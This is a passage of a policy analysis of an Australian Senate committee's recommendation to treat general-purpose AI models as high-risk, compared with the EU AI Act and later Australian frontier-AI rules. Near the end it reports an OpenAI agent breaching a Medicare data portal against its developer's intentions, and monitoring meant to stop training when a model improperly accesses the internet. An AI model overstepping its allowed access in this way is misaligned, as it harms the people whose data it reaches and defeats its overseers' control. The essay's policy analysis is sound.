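| Lack of transparency | Both: secrecy is a choice, and it hides risks | Make developers keep records and explain a model's data and limits |
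| Market power | The companies' position | Nothing directly |
| Aversion to accountability and regulation | Conduct | Replace promises with duties, if someone enforces them |
| Use of copyrighted work, which the committee called theft | Conduct | Require developers to obtain data legally and disclose its source |
| Scraping of personal information without consent | Both: conduct that harms privacy | The same, although privacy law decides what is legal |
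| Breadth and scale of possible applications | Risk | Require risk management and testing |
| Avoidance of the committee's questions | Conduct | Very little |

### What the companies told the committee

Amazon, Google and Meta all said that they train their models on publicly available information, and that website owners can opt out through robots.txt, a file listing the pages that automated crawlers should leave alone. This gives some control to a newspaper that runs its own site, but none to a novelist whose book someone else has uploaded or to a person in a stranger's photograph.

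The committee learned less about the data the companies hold on their own users, which it thought gave them a competitive advantage in building language models. Amazon confirmed that it uses a "limited number of voice recordings" from its Alexa devices to improve the service. When the committee asked about material on Prime Video, Kindle and Audible, Amazon said it does not disclose specific sources of training data.

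Meta confirmed that it had trained models on Facebook and Instagram posts set to "public", going back to 2007. It did not say whether it also used private messages from Messenger and WhatsApp. It presented its exclusion of under-18s' accounts as responsible practice, but did not say whether this protected children in photographs their parents had posted. Nor did it say what happens to a teenager's posts when the teenager turns 18. Asked whether someone posting in 2007 could have knowingly consented to AI training, Meta's director of global privacy policy answered, "I can't speak to what people did or did not know."

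Google's case is less clear-cut. The committee sent it a list of 28 products and asked which had supplied user data for training. Google replied that it trains only on publicly available data. Taken literally, that rules out every private service on the list, including Gmail. But a Google witness had also said that the company does not train on Cloud and Workspace customers' data unless they have given permission or opted in. If any customers have done so, Google's reply was incomplete. The committee therefore had good reason to want an answer for each product.

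The committee supplemented evidence from its hearings with Stanford University researchers' Foundation Model Transparency Index. The index uses 100 indicators to assess what a developer discloses about the resources behind a model, the model itself and its use after release. In the May 2024 edition, OpenAI's GPT-4 scored 49, Google's Gemini 47 and Amazon's Titan 41, among the lowest results. Developers were most secretive about data, particularly whether their training sets contained copyrighted, licensed or personal material.

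In the 2025 edition of the index, the average score fell to 40, from 58 the year before. The researchers had also revised the indicators, so the two figures are not strictly comparable. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14. This gap suggests that developers can disclose far more than most of them do, which helps the committee's case for compulsory rules. However, the index measures disclosure rather than danger, so a developer could score highly for documenting a hazardous model.

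### Risk and conduct

The companies' conduct is a fair reason to prefer binding duties to voluntary ones, but a poor basis for deciding which technology is high-risk. A general-purpose model would be on the list even if its developer had licensed every book in its training data and answered all of the senators' questions. A company with a dreadful compliance record could sell a narrow image-recognition system that this part of the list doesn't cover.

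The guardrails would also leave some of the conduct untouched. They do not cover market power, which is a matter for competition law. They would require lawfully obtained data, but copyright law determines what is lawful, and much of the training happens overseas. The Australian Government (2026) has said it is not considering a copyright exception for text and data mining, which would let developers copy works for training without permission. A duty to keep records would help a regulator pursue the unanswered questions more than it would help a Senate committee, which already has powers to demand evidence but may struggle to use them against a company's staff abroad.

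Breadth of application is the best of the seven reasons, because a flaw in one model can reappear in every product built on it. The committee could have made a stronger argument from the dangers it attributed to frontier models elsewhere in its report. It had also noted that Australia signed the Bletchley Declaration in November 2023, in which 28 signatories at the first international AI safety summit referred to possible "serious, even catastrophic, harm" from frontier AI. The committee left these dangers out of its seven reasons. However, they would have justified strict duties for a few developers, while the committee was recommending duties for all general-purpose models.

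### A model is not a use

Putting a technology on a list of high-risk uses can subject even low-risk applications of it to the rules for high-risk AI. Suppose a bakery's website has a chatbot that runs on a large language model and answers questions about opening hours. If deploying such a model is itself a high-risk use, the bakery is a deployer of high-risk AI. It would need a risk management process, records for outside inspection and perhaps a conformity assessment.

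The committee probably did not intend this. It wrote that listing the models would hold "these developers" to higher standards of testing, transparency and accountability, and did not mention their customers. But the guardrails apply to both deployers and developers, so Parliament would have to specify that the listing covers only developers.

Even developers cannot meet every guardrail. Suppose the software company that sells a credit-scoring tool to a bank built the tool on another firm's language model. The model's developer can secure the model, test it for dangerous abilities, document its training data and warn customers about its weaknesses. It cannot tell loan applicants that AI influenced a decision or hear their complaints, because it has no contact with them. It also cannot easily test whether the finished tool rejects too many applicants from one group. The software company and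 the bank have to do those things.

There is still a good reason to regulate a general-purpose model before anyone has chosen a use for it. The committee recorded a warning from the government's 2023 consultation that risk-based rules can miss unpredictable risks, "particularly for frontier models designed for general-purpose application". Principles based on the harm from a particular use are hard to apply to a product with thousands of uses. Almost any capable model could serve some harmful purpose, so a developer would struggle to show that its own was low-risk, and a regulator would struggle to say which purposes to count. The Coalition senators' complaint that a list is redundant is therefore weakest for these models, because naming them would settle whether they are high-risk, which the principles leave open.

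The Department of Industry, Science and Resources had put general-purpose models in a separate category, and its proposals paper asked whether the guardrails should apply to all of them. It also asked how to identify the high-risk ones, suggesting the principles, a threshold for the computing power used in training, or advice from a scientific panel. The committee in effect supported applying the guardrails to every general-purpose model, and did not discuss how to identify the high-risk ones.

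### Who can afford to comply

Some companies opposed high-risk status for their general-purpose models in submissions to the government's consultation. The committee reported one of their arguments, that compliance would be burdensome, and replied that firms with the resources to develop these models also have the resources to comply.

That is hard to dispute for Amazon, Google and Meta, though it does not show that the duties are worth their cost. It is much less convincing for other organisations. A university group or a start-up can train a modest language model for a small fraction of what a leading one costs, but the recommendation would still cover it because the committee's definition depends on a model's range of uses. Many compliance costs, such as lawyers, documentation and an outside assessor, do not shrink in proportion to the model.

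Open-weight models raise a different problem because their developers publish the trained parameters, so anyone can download the model, run it privately and change it. A well-funded developer can test such a model before release, but even it cannot monitor or withdraw copies on other people's computers. The guardrail on continued monitoring would therefore need a different form for these models, and the case for testing before release is stronger than usual because the developer cannot correct mistakes afterwards.

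The committee's claim fails most clearly for firms that adapt someone else's model. A small company might train an open-weight model a little further on Australian legal documents. Under the department's definition, anyone who adapts a model can be a developer, so this company could take on a developer's duties without having had the resources to build the original. It may also lack the information needed to meet those duties, because the original developer might not have disclosed the training data.

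Recommendation 3 would add to the market power that the committee complained about if small firms responded by giving up on their own models and renting one from Google or Amazon. A threshold based on capability or scale would reduce this risk, as would a rule making firms that adapt a model responsible only for their changes.

### Europe's separate chapter

The EU AI Act has both kinds of limit. It covers general-purpose models in a chapter separate from the list of high-risk uses, and divides the duties into two levels.

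Every provider of a general-purpose model has to:

- keep technical documentation for the authorities;
- give information to companies that build on the model;
- have a policy for complying with EU copyright law;
- publish a summary of the content used for training.

The last two requirements directly address the committee's complaints about copyright and secrecy. A provider that releases a model under a free and open-source licence and makes its parameters public is exempt from the first two requirements but must still meet the others.

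The Act places extra duties on providers of models with "systemic risk", its term for large-scale risk from the most capable models. They must assess and reduce the systemic risks, report serious incidents, protect the model against theft and intrusion, and evaluate it, including by trying to make it misbehave. The open-source exception does not apply to these providers.

A model's level depends partly on the computing power used to train it. As a rule of thumb, the European Commission's guidance treats a model as general-purpose if its training used more than 10²³ arithmetic operations and it can generate language, or images or video from text. At 10²⁵ operations, a hundred times as many, the Act presumes systemic risk. The provider can contest that presumption, and the Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk. Under the Commission's guidance, a company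 that modifies a model normally becomes a provider only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. The firm with the legal documents would almost certainly use less.

Computing power is a crude measure, since better methods can produce a capable model with less of it. But a developer can estimate it before training starts, which gives earlier notice than a test of harm would. In Australia, a similar threshold would exempt the university group while covering the companies that the committee questioned.

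A voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, describes ways to meet the duties on transparency, copyright and safety. Amazon, Google and OpenAI signed it. Meta refused but is still bound by the Act. The duties began to apply on 2 August 2025, though models already on the market have until 2 August 2027 to comply. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has had the power to enforce them. It can demand information, evaluate models, order a provider to restrict or withdraw one, and fine providers up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. These rules are enforceable well before those for listed high-risk uses, which the EU postponed.

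The Senate committee's summary of the Act omits the chapter and relies on a description by Universities Australia that covers only the rules for applications. The committee did cite the Future of Life Institute's 2022 paper *General Purpose AI and the AI Act*, but only for its definition of frontier models. This is a significant oversight because the committee counted consistency with Europe among the benefits of an Australian Act, yet recommended a different structure from the European one for general-purpose models without acknowledging the difference.

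### The government turns to developers

Until the spring of 2026, the government showed little interest in a special regime for companies that build models. In July, Prime Minister Albanese, industry minister Ayres and assistant minister Charlton announced national standards in *AI in Australia's interests*. They concentrated on large data centres, which would have to underwrite their own new power supply and use water efficiently. They also said that no company should train AI on Australian creative works without the artist's control. They expected legislation in early 2027 and set up an Office of AI in the prime minister's department to speed up the work.

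The government planned to address safety mainly through other laws. Priorities published by the Attorney-General's Department that month included a digital duty of care, further privacy reform, talks on AI in the workplace and a look at consumer law, with different ministers leading different parts. This plan resembled Option 1, which the committee had rejected, but without the guardrails.

In June 2026, an AI agent developed by OpenAI breached a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI did not tell the government until September. Prime Minister Albanese called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable", according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026).

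On 12 October, the Joint Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence sent the prime minister a letter with early advice. Xinhua's *Australian inquiry calls for independent safety checks of AI companies* (2026) reported that the committee wanted independent experts inside leading AI companies to report safety findings and incidents. It also wanted companies to give security agencies early access to new models as a condition of training them in Australia. OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, had told the inquiry that the company would support mandatory reporting of similar incidents. The Queenslander's *‘Political’ concerns after AI inquiry’s letter vetted* (2026) reported an accusation that the government had vetted the letter.

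On 10 November, the government announced a dedicated AI safety regulator and mandatory duties for frontier developers as part of the national standards. Companies would have to secure their models throughout development and deployment, manage serious risks and quickly report incidents, including "misaligned behavior" that conflicts with the developer's intentions. The New Indian Express' *Australia to launch AI safety regulator after OpenAI's breach* (2026) reported that the rules would apply to every frontier AI company wanting to operate in Australia, but that the government had not yet detailed the penalties. Lexie White's *Australia rolls out new AI regulator, frontier model security obligations* adds that developers would have to publish safety frameworks and accept independent evaluations.

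The AI Safety Institute would carry out those evaluations. It would still not be a regulator, but a regulator would now back its findings. The institute is part of the industry department, so it is independent of the developers but not of the government. A legal duty to allow testing would achieve little without competent testers, and the Australian Computer Society, which represents technology workers, asked how the government would ensure that the people testing models and investigating incidents were competent.

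The government also accepted all 18 recommendations of a rapid review of the Medicare breach. One is that agencies consider changes to criminal law, such as an offence for a company that fails to take reasonable steps to prevent harmful conduct by a model it developed. There may be a gap in existing law, since it is unclear whether the breach was illegal in Australia.

Later in November, the Joint Select Committee's final report made more than 40 recommendations. Dynamic Business lists a new safety regulator among the report's subjects. Telecompaper's *Australian AI committee backs data centre investment and local compute* reports that the committee supported training advanced models in Australia and wanted conditions on the companies that do it. The report has a kind of cross-party backing that the 2024 committee lacked, at least on early safety checks, as Jonno Duniam, a senator from the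 opposition Liberal Party, co-chaired the inquiry.

### The plan and Recommendation 3

The November plan shares the central idea of Recommendation 3, that developers should have duties because of the model they build, before anyone knows all the ways customers will use it. The duties cover much of the same ground as the guardrails on testing, transparency and accountability, and a regulator could punish companies that ignore them. In the Medicare breach, the government also saw for itself a developer that was slow to disclose something important, which was one of the Senate committee's main complaints.

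The breach, however, points to a danger that the Senate committee's approach was poorly designed to catch. A list of high-risk uses is based on the assumption that someone is using the system for a purpose. An agent that acts against its developer's intentions can do harm without any customer choosing a harmful use, and possibly before the model is on sale. OpenAI's remedy, as Kwon described it, includes monitoring that lets staff stop training if a model accesses the internet improperly. A check before release may come too late to prevent such harm, but rules on security during development can apply during training.

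The plan is also much narrower. Government documents define frontier AI as the most sophisticated models at the cutting edge, which should exclude the university group and the firm that adapts a model for lawyers. But the models at the cutting edge will change, so the government will need a threshold or a power to designate models if developers are to know whether the plan covers them. Nothing in the announcement limits market power, and the promise to artists belongs to a separate part of the standards.

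The new regulator would also not replace the economy-wide Act that Recommendation 3 was meant to fit into. If the software company builds its credit-scoring tool on a frontier model, the model's developer would have to test for serious risks and report dangerous incidents. But the plan would still not require the software company to check the tool for unfair discrimination before selling it to the bank, because the company would not be a frontier developer.
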